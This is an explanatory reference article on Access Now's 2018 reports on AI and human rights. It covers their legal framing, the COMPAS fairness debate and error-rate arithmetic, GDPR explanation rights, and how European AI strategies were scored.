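# Access Now's 2018 reports on artificial intelligence, human rights and European regulation

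## What Access Now published in 2018 and why it argued from human rights law

Access Now is an international non-profit organisation that campaigns for human rights online. In November 2018 it published two reports on artificial intelligence (AI). *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, with Lindsey Andersen as lead author, lists the rights that AI can harm and proposes safeguards. *Mapping Regulatory Proposals for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* compares the AI plans of European governments and institutions with a set of human rights criteria. In both reports, Access Now wanted to judge AI by human rights law at a time when governments and companies were mostly writing ethics principles for it.

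Access Now began during the 2009 Iranian election as an emergency team of technologists who helped people get back online while their government blocked and censored the internet. Brett Solomon, a co-founder, ran it until 2024. The organisation has more than 130 staff, runs a round-the-clock digital security helpline, gives grants to small groups and lobbies governments and companies. Since 2011 it has also organised RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. The government of Zambia, the host country, effectively cancelled the 2026 edition, and RightsCon (2026) announced a series of replacement events, starting with a 24-hour online summit.

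Access Now received about 53% of its income between 2010 and 2021 from development agencies, 27% from foundations and just under 17% from companies, according to its *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability*. It takes no money from the US government and says it refuses any funding that could influence its policy positions. The Vodafone Institute, the think tank of the telecoms company Vodafone, supported the mapping report. The independent researcher Cori Crider did extensive work on that report.

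The corporate sponsor's interest, if it had one, was probably in stricter regulation of internet platforms rather than in the softened conclusions that readers might suspect. Telecoms companies had long complained that these platforms faced lighter rules than they did. Access Now repeatedly relies on a speech to a telecoms forum by Giovanni Buttarelli, then European Data Protection Supervisor (the official who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data), who said that tech had been "largely outside the reach of regulation" for two decades. But Access Now had already called for binding rules in May 2018, in a declaration with Amnesty International, so there is little reason to attribute that demand to the sponsor.

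Andersen describes the first report as a "preliminary scoping" of the subject worldwide, and one of its four main recommendations is more research. The mapping report covers the European Commission, Europe's data protection regulators, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with a wider membership) and national plans from France to Finland. Access Now worked from published strategy papers and interviews with experts, and left out most general law, such as employment law, that might also apply to AI systems.

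Both reports deal with narrow AI, systems that each do one kind of task, such as recognising images, translating text or scoring a loan applicant. Andersen, relying on a 2016 White House report, wrote that general-purpose AI was at least decades away. Models that write, program and answer questions on most subjects arrived within a few years, so neither report covers the kind of AI that most people now use.

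In *AccessNow maps regulatory proposals for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, dated 19 November 2018, the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argued that "AI" was a questionable starting point for regulation. It pointed out that automated cars, high-frequency trading and medical diagnosis all involve AI, yet it makes little sense to treat them alike. COMPAS, a US program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, matters a great deal but would not count as AI by most accounts. AlgorithmWatch wanted regulators to look at automated decisions, whatever the software behind them. The objection is a good one, and Andersen had already partly answered it, since the recommendations to governments cover any algorithmic decision system, "regardless of whether it uses AI".

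The timing explains much of the European emphasis. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied only since May 2018. In March, the Observer had revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data from some 50 million Facebook profiles. The British regulator announced in July that it intended to fine Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old law. The GDPR raised that maximum to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. In April, the European Commission had published its plans for AI, which dealt largely with investment but also promised ethics guidelines, to be drawn up with advice from a group of 52 experts. *Europe poised to lead on rights-respecting artificial intelligence* records that Access Now's European policy manager, Fanny Hidvégi, won a seat in that group. The organisation was therefore helping to write the guidelines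 while criticising the turn to ethics.

### The Toronto Declaration

Access Now had worked out its legal position some months before the reports. Amnesty International and Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018) is a statement on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system derives its rules from data. Access Now (2018) announced the launch on 16 May 2018, at the opening of RightsCon in Toronto, after more than 30 experts had spent the previous day drafting the text together. Andersen wrongly dates the release to March 2018, though Andersen's footnote links to a folder for May. The launch announcement describes a drafting committee of activists and academics, and the Declaration's first endorsers were Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. The announcement mentions no AI company, although Andersen writes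 that Access Now released the Declaration with "human rights organizations and AI companies".

Andersen's advice to companies is adapted from the Declaration, which the mapping report also cites under its criterion on discrimination. Amnesty International and Access Now use the Declaration to ask states to investigate a system for discrimination before they buy it and throughout its use, to disclose where they use machine learning, and to keep "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can adequately scrutinise, out of high-risk settings. They ask companies to look for harm to rights, prevent it and account publicly for what they did.

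*Privacy and Freedom of Expression in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Privacy International and Article 19 in April 2018, had already applied human rights law to AI for the two rights in its title. Andersen's report for Access Now covered nearly all human rights.

At the launch, Access Now called the Declaration a global ethics framework "that is legally binding". The Declaration is not itself binding, as *New Toronto Declaration calls on algorithms to respect human rights*, a press account from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noted at once. It refers to existing law that is binding, though far more firmly on states than on companies.

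### What the law consists of and whom it binds

The core of international human rights law is three UN documents: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The first Covenant covers rights such as liberty, fair trial, privacy and free expression, and the second covers rights such as work, health and education. Andersen takes her list of rights from these documents and adds data protection, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats as a separate right. The Universal Declaration is not a treaty, and the Covenants, which are treaties, bind only the states that have ratified them. In 2018 the United States had not ratified the Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and China had not ratified the one on civil and political rights. So although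 the rights belong to everyone, people cannot rely on them equally in every country. Europeans are better placed because they can also invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court in Strasbourg.

States have the main responsibility for upholding human rights. They must respect rights (not violate them), protect them (stop others, including companies, from violating them) and fulfil them (take active steps so that people can enjoy them). If a police force buys risk-scoring software from a private vendor, the state is still responsible for the results.

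Amnesty International and Access Now deliberately write of the "obligations" of states but the "responsibility" of companies. The standard for companies comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing effort to identify, prevent and account for harm to rights. The Guiding Principles are soft law, which has no legal force. They become hard law, enforceable by courts and regulators, only where a legislature writes them into a statute. Andersen's statement that respecting human rights is "required of both governments and companies alike" blurs this difference between states and companies. Much of what Access Now called human rights law was about as enforceable against a private AI developer in 2018 as an ethics code, although it had far wider agreement behind it.

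The GDPR was the main exception, which is why both reports give it so much attention. It governs how companies and most public bodies use personal data, while a separate directive covers the police. Organisations must collect data for a stated purpose, take no more than that purpose needs, and be able to show that they comply. Article 22 prohibits, with exceptions, fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations must also assess the impact of high-risk processing before they begin it. Public regulators called data protection authorities, such as France's CNIL and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, enforce these rules.

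Andersen overstates the law in writing that the GDPR "requires opt-in consent". Consent is one of several lawful grounds for using data. The Charter article that Andersen quotes elsewhere allows consent or "some other legitimate basis laid down by law". AlgorithmWatch observed that the GDPR does not protect people from predictive policing if the system uses no personal data, and Access Now concedes this too. Maps that rank neighbourhoods by expected crime, built from aggregate arrest records, can reproduce racial bias and still fall entirely outside data protection law.

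### Law against ethics

Google, Microsoft and DeepMind had all published ethics principles by the time Andersen wrote, and Andersen gives the principles some credit for helping researchers set limits for themselves. But Andersen argues that human rights are "more universal and well-defined than ethics principles" and are backed by institutions that can hold someone to account and order redress. A person harmed by a powerful government or large company can use the language and procedures of human rights to contest what happened, whereas a company that writes its own principles usually also decides whether it has kept them. The Toronto Declaration's *Human rights and AI* is blunter, calling ethical principles "not universal, measurable or enforceable".

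Both texts keep a role for ethics. Andersen gives the example of a company that promises to avoid reinforcing negative social biases. The right to non-discrimination can define what that promise means, and human rights bodies can offer a remedy if the company breaks it. But Andersen goes too far in adding that a use of AI that people consider unethical probably also violates human rights. An app that learns how to keep adults playing long after they have stopped enjoying it may be unethical without breaching anything in the Covenants.

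The mapping report is more suspicious in tone. Most of the European strategies covered ethics at length but included little about how existing or future law might constrain AI. Access Now warns authorities not to let ethics become "a smokescreen for an unregulated technical environment", and singles out Denmark's digital strategy for mentioning ethics while mainly seeking looser rules. It also quotes a study by Council of Europe experts, who suspected that talk of ethics could be "a tactical move by some actors who want to avoid strict regulation". The evidence for these suspicions about motives is thin. Some of the experts Access Now interviewed thought it a good sign that companies were engaging with ethics early, while others found the word too vague to be useful. Despite their suspicion, the Council of Europe experts recommended transparency, risk assessments and new ethical frameworks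 ahead of direct regulation, because they thought policymakers still understood too little.

There is a serious case for using ethics to supplement the law rather than avoid it. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, made part of it in a 2018 advisory report for the French government. In the passage that Access Now quotes, ethics fills the gap between what AI can now do and what the law allows. Legislation is slow, and engineers regularly make choices that legislators did not foresee. Villani therefore wanted engineers to be trained in ethics so that they could recognise moral problems. In the same report, he insists that legislation must control AI and that restraints added as an afterthought come too late.

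The European Data Protection Supervisor's ethics advisers doubted that the law's existing concepts fit the new technology. Data protection law assumes that an organisation knows why it is collecting data, yet much of the value of machine learning lies in finding patterns that nobody was looking for. The law also treats personal data as something a person controls, almost like property. The advisers disagreed, arguing that "my data" is closer to "my hands" than to "my car". These questions concern what the statute ought to protect, so a court cannot settle them by reading it more closely. Still, the advisers did not want looser rules, and they said expressly that ethics should not fill gaps in data protection law with norms that are harder to enforce.

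Access Now and its more thoughtful opponents agree that law sets the minimum and that ethics may require more. They disagree about how long to wait before writing new law. Access Now argues that it is hardly too soon to consider binding limits, because AI already influences decisions about jobs, credit and parole. This argument is stronger than the claim that talk of ethics is a smokescreen, since it holds even if everyone who talks about ethics is sincere.

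Neither report adequately tests the claim that rights are better defined. Non-discrimination is the strongest example for it. The definition that Amnesty International and Access Now quote from the UN Human Rights Committee lists forbidden grounds, such as race, sex and religion, and covers any distinction with the "purpose or effect" of impairing equal rights, so a developer cannot use good intentions as a defence. No company principle about "fairness" was as exact. But the definition sets no limit on the difference in error rates between two groups that a court should accept.

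Most other rights permit exceptions. The Covenant allows a state to restrict freedom of movement if the restriction is provided by law and necessary to protect national security, public order, public health, morals or the rights of others. It forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. Some rights, notably the bans on torture and slavery, permit no exceptions, but Andersen leaves those two out, having found no current or imminent AI violations of them. With a few exceptions, such as the freedom to hold opinions, the remaining rights have to be balanced case by case.

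The mapping report includes the example of facial recognition that UK police tested at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017. A judge would ask whether a sufficiently clear law authorised the cameras, whether the police had a legitimate aim, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and whether the benefit justified scanning a crowd of people not suspected of anything. The last two questions require the same kind of judgement an ethics board would make, and competent judges could differ. Andersen can safely conclude that round-the-clock monitoring of a whole population would almost certainly violate privacy, but few real cases are that clear.

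Human rights law is only somewhat more specific than ethics principles about what it demands, but it is much more specific about how a dispute proceeds, including who decides, in what order the questions come, and who has to justify what. Once a person shows that a state has interfered with a right, the state must justify the interference. Access Now wanted that rule for AI in general, and wrote in early 2019 that society should not have to prove where AI does not belong. A person in a dispute with a company has this advantage only where ordinary legislation grants it, as the GDPR does by requiring those who use personal data to demonstrate that they comply.

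## How the human rights report identifies harms and proposes safeguards

Andersen goes through the main human rights treaties right by right. Under each of twelve headings, Andersen quotes the treaty, describes uses of AI that violate or might violate the right, and usually adds a "Looking forward" passage on harms that could come later. The Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection*, part of a handbook on AI, follows a similar plan. The method is useful because it identifies harms outside the familiar debate about bias. For example, YouTube removed more than 100,000 videos documenting atrocities in Syria, although its own policy made exceptions for violent footage of documentary value.

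| Rights | Present harm or risk | "Looking forward" |
|---|---|---|
| Life, liberty, fair trial | Reoffending scores influence bail and sentences | Wrongful arrests after face matches |
| Privacy, data protection | Police collect social media posts in bulk | Constant tracking by sensors and cameras |
| Movement | Governments could predict where people will go | Errors in automated travel bans |
| Expression, belief, assembly | Filters delete lawful posts | Chatbot harassment; governments pre-empt protests |
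| Equality | Ads suggest arrest records for Black-sounding names | Face recognition errors fall mostly on people of colour |
| Political participation | Bots spread false claims in elections | Surveillance deters voters |
| Ban on propaganda for war and hatred | None given | Deepfakes of leaders declaring war |
| Work, standard of living | Automation eliminates some jobs | Mass unemployment; unexplained welfare decisions |
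| Health | Software could put cost before patients | Insurers set prices by personal habits |
| Education | Admissions software repeats past preferences | Predictions close off subjects to pupils |
| Culture, science | Governments could identify and repress cultural groups | None given |
| Marriage, children, family | None given | Fertility screening limits who may marry |

The report separates present harms from future ones, but much of its "present" material on movement, health and culture describes what governments or companies could do. At least five of the twelve headings contain no documented violation by an AI system. That is acceptable in a preliminary study, but it weakens Andersen's claim that AI "affects nearly every internationally recognized human right".

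Andersen's list of rights leaves out the right to social security and the bans on torture and slavery. Omitting social security is too cautious, because the passage on living standards describes American agencies that automate decisions on health care and food assistance. *Case studies Impermissable AI biometrics September 2020* (2020), from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, includes SyRI, a system Dutch authorities used to look for welfare fraud. A court in The Hague stopped SyRI in February 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to private life.

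### Why AI systems cause these harms

Andersen traces most of the harms to biased data, opaque systems and small error rates applied to very large numbers of people.

Bias can enter through the data. A university that trains admissions software on its past students, for example, will get software that prefers similar students. Bias can also enter through the variables that developers choose. A lender may leave race out of a credit model but include income or postal code, which act as proxies for it. In an example Andersen takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, the lender ZestFinance considered whether loan applicants used correct spelling and capital letters, so people with poor English, many of them immigrants, could pay more interest. Higher interest makes a loan harder to repay, and if more of these borrowers then default, the lender's data will seem to confirm that poor spelling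 predicts default.

Older software applied rules that a programmer had written, so people could trace a result to a rule. Machine learning systems adjust themselves to many patterns, and Andersen writes that people cannot trace their decisions. When Google Photos labelled some pictures of Black people as gorillas in 2015, Google's engineers could not find out why, so they removed the monkey-related labels. Other systems are opaque only because the vendor keeps the formula secret. Andersen does not always separate the two kinds of opacity, although they need different remedies. A court order to disclose a formula would end the secrecy but would not make a very large neural network intelligible.

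### The border calculation

To show how a small error rate can affect many people, Andersen imagines that US border officials photograph every traveller and compare the photos with a database of known or suspected criminals and terrorists. About 75.9 million people arrived in the United States in 2016, so a system that was 99.9% accurate would misidentify about 75,900 of them. Andersen asks how many of those people officials would wrongly detain, but gives no estimate.

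The answer depends on how many travellers are on the list, which Andersen does not say. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 are, and that the system catches 99.9% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then raises 999 correct alerts and about 75,900 false ones, so only 1.3% of its alerts are correct. An officer who trusts each alert because the system is "99.9% accurate" will be wrong about almost everyone it flags. For even half of the alerts to be correct, the system could wrongly flag at most about one in 76,000 of the travellers who are not on the list.

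About 208 false alerts a day, spread over every port of entry in the country, would be tolerable if each led only to a second look at a passport, but not if each led to hours in a cell. Andersen also doesn't compare the system with human officers, who misidentify people too. Access Now's *Human rights matter in the AI debate*, which introduced the report and a companion case study on AI surveillance, describes the worse outcome. A hidden camera classifies a conference visitor as a likely terrorist, and officials interrogate the visitor and leave them alone for hours without an explanation.

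Real systems have done worse than Andersen's imaginary one. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software, at its default setting, to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. Andersen reports 28 false matches, about 5% of those scanned. People of colour made up 38% of the false matches but 20% of Congress, though 28 matches is a small sample. GISWatch's *AI policing of people, streets and speech* reports that more than 90% of the matches at certain events in the UK were wrong, as the calculation would lead one to expect when police scan a crowd for a few wanted people.

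### COMPAS

Andersen's main example of bias is COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending. The evidence comes from *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, which obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Andersen reports that only 20% of the people whom COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes did so, and that 61% of those it rated likely to reoffend were arrested again for any crime. Andersen also calls the score heavily biased against Black defendants, but omits the figures that support this claim. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black people and 47.7% of white people as lower risk.

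Andersen goes further and writes that the software led to longer sentences for Black defendants. ProPublica's statistics cover only the risk labels, and its evidence about sentences comes from individual cases. One is that of Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The lawyers had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's high score and imposed two years in prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS. The case is good evidence that a score can lengthen a sentence, but it does not show how often this happens or to whom.

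Andersen does not mention the dispute over ProPublica's analysis. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score was equally predictive for both races. ProPublica agreed that about 60% of the people rated higher risk went on to reoffend, whether they were Black or white. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a separate rejoinder in a US courts journal, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias.

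Nor does Andersen mention the mathematics that explains the dispute, which was available well before November 2018. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities are tied together within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders not rated high risk. If two groups have different values of p but the same PPV, they must differ in FPR, FNR or both.

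In the data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A hypothetical score, applied to 1,000 people from each group, flags 65% of the reoffenders in both groups and is right about 61% of the people it flags in both. Among the Black defendants, it correctly flags about 332 people and wrongly flags 212 of the 490 who will not reoffend, or 43%. Among the white defendants, it correctly flags about 254 and wrongly flags 162 of 610, or 27%. The groups therefore come out equal on Northpointe's measure, the share of flagged people who reoffend, but very different on ProPublica's, the share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged.

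*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. It considers three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability of reoffending in each group, the average score among people who reoffend should be equal across groups, and so should the average score among people who do not. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The proof applies to human judges as well as software, so abolishing the score would not remove the conflict.

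*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right because they measured different things. That is correct about the statistics, but it does not show that COMPAS is fair, because the proofs take the recorded reoffending rates as given, and those rates come from arrests. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, point out that police often arrest some groups at higher rates than others, so scores trained on arrests can reinforce bias. Andersen's point about biased data therefore still holds. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year files, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. This made high-risk ratings look more reliable than they were and low-risk ratings less reliable,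 but barely changed the false positive rates.

Someone still has to decide which errors matter most, and that depends on what the score is used for. Chouldechova notes that a high score may bring a benefit, such as extra support, rather than a penalty. Where a high score leads to longer detention, there is a good case for giving most weight to errors that wrongly rate people as dangerous. Andersen comes close to this point when objecting that engineers at private vendors "code policy choices" that neither officials nor the public see. Choosing between fairness measures is one of those policy choices, and it would have been a better example than the claim that COMPAS is simply biased.

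Two of Andersen's legal arguments about risk scores are also too broad. Andersen writes that such systems "are not prescribed by law", which could make detention based on them arbitrary. But Chouldechova notes that statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia allow their use in sentencing. Andersen also argues that a high score may undermine the presumption of innocence. That objection applies much better to bail than to sentencing, which happens only after a conviction.

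### Data protection rights

Andersen's first recommendation is comprehensive data protection law modeled on the GDPR. Access Now's *AI and human rights*, a short position paper, also recommends such laws and specifies that they should include a right to explanation. A bank that uses software to refuse loans shows the GDPR's effect more clearly than the American border system or COMPAS, since neither of those falls under the GDPR.

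The rights to information and access let an applicant find out that software made the decision and which data it used. The right to rectification lets the applicant correct a wrong income figure, but it does not help when accurate data lead to a bad prediction. The rights to restrict processing and to erasure can, in some circumstances, make the bank stop using or delete the applicant's data. Andersen suggests that people could use these rights to halt a contested system temporarily. That is optimistic, because one person's request covers only that person's data and the system keeps running for everyone else.

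Andersen also writes that the right to object keeps a human involved in important decisions, but this protection comes mainly from Article 22, which gives people a right to human review of many fully automated decisions. Companies could once avoid the article by having one firm produce a score and another formally make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

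In 2018 the right to an explanation was less settled than Andersen implies. The GDPR mentions it by name only in its preamble, while the binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice largely confirmed Andersen's reading in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. A complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

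### Safeguards for governments and companies

Andersen sets a stricter standard for governments than for companies. States have the primary duty under human rights law, they can directly take away a person's liberty, and people cannot switch to another police force as they can sometimes switch banks. Andersen adds that government systems often contain value judgements that belong in the political process. For example, police in Durham, England, assessed suspects with software that its designers had calibrated to avoid rating dangerous people as low risk, which made it more likely to rate harmless people as high risk. That may be a defensible policy, but voters should be able to know about it and object.

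Before buying a system, a government should publish its purpose, goals and parameters, invite public comment and consult the people it may affect. It should also carry out a human rights impact assessment, a study of which rights the system could harm and how to prevent the harm, and keep repeating it while the system is in use. Independent experts should test the system, and the vendor should take part. If officials cannot reduce the risk enough, they should abandon the purchase or shut the system down. *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States' Decisions to Deploy AI* argues that human rights law already implies a duty to assess, since a state cannot avoid violations without first working out what its actions will do.

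Once a system is running, Andersen wants the government to report regularly on where it uses AI, tell people when a system has made a decision affecting their rights, and avoid any system that a person cannot meaningfully understand. Confidentiality agreements with vendors should not prevent public scrutiny. People should be able to appeal individual decisions, and the public should be able to challenge whether the system is used at all. Officials who operate the system need training, and its use in areas such as criminal justice needs significant human oversight.

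For companies, human rights due diligence means consulting affected groups, correcting the system, tracking the results and publishing the risks they find. Independent auditors should examine high-risk systems, and a company should stop a deployment if it cannot reduce the risks. It should also give people a clear way to complain and obtain redress. These duties mostly resemble those of governments, but governments must be fully transparent, while companies need to be transparent only "to the extent possible". Andersen insists that commercial interests must give way when the state is the customer, so a vendor that sells to the police cannot use the weaker standard.

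The power to stop a system is the most valuable of these proposals and the least developed. Andersen does not say how much risk is too much, or who should make that judgment when the agency that wants the system is also assessing it. Openness alone may not be enough. Andersen acknowledges in a footnote that Pennsylvania held public consultations and published data, yet still used problematic systems. Human oversight has a similar weakness, since a judge, not the software, sentenced Paul Zilly.

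Andersen's last recommendation is more research, particularly on economic disruption and war, for which data protection and transparency offer little help.

### Does explanation hurt innovation?

Opponents of these duties argued that outsiders would learn little about a complex system from its code and data, and that publishing them would let rivals copy it. They also said a duty to explain would force developers to build simpler, less accurate systems. Andersen replies that independent experts can use training data and outputs to look for bias even if nobody can read the whole model. Andersen concedes part of the objection, sensibly suggesting that a company could show its code to trusted auditors instead if publishing it really would damage the company.

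On accuracy, Andersen argues that useful explanations are already possible. A university's software could report that grades accounted for 20% of an applicant's ranking and standardised tests for 25%. DeepMind had built a system that diagnoses eye disease and marks the parts of the scan it relied on. Explanations also help developers find mistakes. Researchers at the University of Washington deliberately trained a poor system to tell huskies from wolves, and it learned to detect snow instead, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background.

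This reply is hard to reconcile with Andersen's earlier statement that people cannot trace the decisions of machine learning systems, unless an explanation can be much less than a trace, as it often is. Common tools such as LIME and SHAP change the inputs slightly and measure how the output changes. This gives an estimate of which inputs influenced a result, but doesn't show how the system works inside. LIME exposed the snow in the husky experiment, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an experiment on COMPAS data in which researchers made both tools give misleadingly fair explanations. A dishonest developer can build a system that detects the artificial test inputs and produces fair results only for those. Such explanations can help a developer find errors, but they are weak evidence for a defendant who has to rely on the vendor's honesty.

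A more reliable approach is to build a model simple enough to read. Singh and Castillo tried this with RisCanvi, a reoffending score that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They assembled records of more than 17,500 releases and trained a points system in which each factor adds a whole number to the score. They compared it with CatBoost, a more complex method that outside auditors had recommended. On people released in 2019, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders) was 70.0% for the points system and 70.7% for CatBoost. The largest gap between groups in false positive rates was 2.5 percentage points for the points system and 11.4 for CatBoost.

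For this kind of decision, then, using a simple model sacrifices almost no accuracy. But the result comes from one prison system and 43 clean variables, and a short points-based score cannot recognise faces or translate sentences. Simple models can also perform poorly. The RisCanvi model in use is fairly simple, and it missed 84% of the people who reoffended.

Singh and Castillo also produced 78 points systems of similar accuracy, and for about 30% of the people released in 2019 these did not all agree. A prisoner could therefore receive a clear explanation of a high score without learning that an equally good model would have given a low one. They propose using the lowest score in such cases, to give the prisoner the benefit of the doubt. Balanced accuracy stayed at 70.6%, but the share of reoffenders missed rose from 17% with a single points system to 31%.

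COMPAS shows how secrecy can cause confusion. ProPublica described its scores as derived from 137 questions. Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, complained in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* that other researchers had made a serious error in treating all 137 as inputs, since most were not used to predict risk. The company could have prevented much of this confusion by publishing the formula.

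### The forecasts

Andersen expected face recognition to cause wrongful arrests, especially of people who are not white. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a false face match. By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches, most of them of Black people. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not disclose using the technology. In several cases, officers had failed to make basic checks, such as confirming an alibi. Andersen was right about the harm, but emphasized the software's error rate more than how readily investigators would trust it.

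Andersen wrote that nobody seemed yet to have used deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of real people, in a propaganda campaign, and warned that governments might use them to fake a leader declaring war. In March 2022 a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling soldiers to surrender, but it fooled few people. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary.

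Andersen also expected chatbots to make political falsehoods more convincing, and the evidence for this is stronger. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that short conversations with AI models changed people's political opinions in experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants were paid and had agreed to talk to a chatbot, so the effect on a real election could be much smaller. Andersen had thought mainly of bots posing as people and of forged recordings, while the models in these experiments persuaded people largely by making many claims, some of them false.

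The forecast that general AI was at least decades away has aged worst. Andersen defined general AI as "systems that exhibit intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks". By that definition it has existed for several years, and the models of 2026 can prove new mathematical theorems. People who reserve the term for systems that match experts at everything can still say it has not arrived, but few would now be confident that it is decades away.

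The mistake affects the safeguards as well as the timeline. Andersen's impact assessment begins with a system's purpose, which is easy to state for a border camera or a score that predicts reoffending. The developer of a general model cannot list everything its customers will do with it, and a customer who uses it to screen job applicants may know little about how it was trained. Andersen asks vendors and clients to divide responsibility clearly, but offers no method for doing so when one model has thousands of uses.

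## How the mapping report scored Europe's AI plans

In the mapping report, Access Now scored policy papers rather than laws, and the papers vary widely in purpose and authority. Three entries cover Europe as a whole. One is the European Commission's plan of April 2018, which included a review of EU rules on product liability and machinery. Another is a study by a group of experts for the Council of Europe. The third combines guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Article 29 Working Party, a joint body of national data protection authorities that became the European Data Protection Board in 2018.

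The national papers are just as varied. For France, Access Now scored both the government's strategy and the Villani report that advised on it. For the UK, it scored the government's strategy, a report by a House of Lords committee and papers by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Germany had only an outline, since its full strategy was not due until November 2018. Finland had interim reports, Denmark had a broader plan for digital growth, and Italy had a paper on AI in public administration. The Nordic and Baltic governments, including Denmark and Finland, had also issued a joint statement. Spain had no strategy yet and received no scores.

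### The criteria and the scale

Access Now lists ten criteria in the main text: transparency, accountability, privacy, freedom of conscience and expression, equality, due process, data protection, collective rights (a free press and fair elections), economic rights and the laws of war. It took them partly from the strategies and partly from issues already widely discussed. Some of the definitions are demanding. If accuracy and explainability conflict in an important area of public life, explainability should generally take priority. Profiling that works as a proxy for race should face the same strict scrutiny as profiling by race.

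The annexed chart has twelve rows. It adds the right to a human decision-maker and collective data rights, keeps elections, and drops the free press. A score of 1 means a paper does not address the right. A 2 means the paper mentions the right without a firm proposal, or leaves it to soft law. A 3 means the paper contains a concrete or hard law proposal.

Access Now gives no overall scores, so the averages below were calculated from its chart for this reference report. They weight every row equally, count a score of "2/3" as 2.5 and omit the one row where the French strategy has no score.

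| Paper | Average |
|---|---|
| Villani report (advice to the French government) | 2.29 |
| Data protection authorities (EU level) | 2.17 |
| ICO | 2.13 |
| House of Lords committee | 2.00 |
| German outline | 1.92 |
| EU strategy | 1.83 |
| Council of Europe study | 1.83 |
| UK strategy | 1.67 |
| French strategy | 1.64 |
| Italian paper | 1.58 |
| Finnish reports | 1.33 |
| Nordic-Baltic statement | 1.33 |
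| Danish plan | 1.00 |

The French and UK governments both scored lower than their own advisers, whose proposals were more detailed than what the governments adopted. In France, Villani had proposed discrimination impact assessments, public money for groups that investigate AI, and collective lawsuits over data. The French strategy mostly kept the softer ideas, such as an expert panel and research on explainable models, although it promised to publish the algorithms that the state uses. The UK government, which scored lower than the Lords committee and the regulator, had no plans to make businesses tell the public when and how they use AI to make decisions about people.

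Comparisons between countries are much weaker. Germany's lead over the EU is one point in one row, and Germany probably should not have that point. It has a 3 for freedom of expression, apparently because of NetzDG, its law against online hate speech. The law threatens large platforms with heavy fines, which encourages them to delete posts automatically. Access Now itself calls the criticism of NetzDG's effect on free expression "severe but, in our view justified". A government scores higher for having a hard law on a subject, even if the law harms the right in question. With a 1 in that row, Germany would average 1.75 and fall below the EU.

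Other scores are hard to reconcile with the text. Privacy has the highest average of any row, 2.31, yet Access Now concludes that most strategies do not address it adequately. It writes that only the Council of Europe explicitly addresses due process, but seven of the thirteen papers score 2 or more for it. The Lords committee scores 3 for the laws of war, although Access Now describes no proposal on weapons from the committee. Access Now also does not say who assigned the scores, whether anyone checked them, or which passages justified them. In the final recommendations, the entry on freedom of expression covers bias and anti-discrimination law and does not mention expression, an editing error that a check should have caught.

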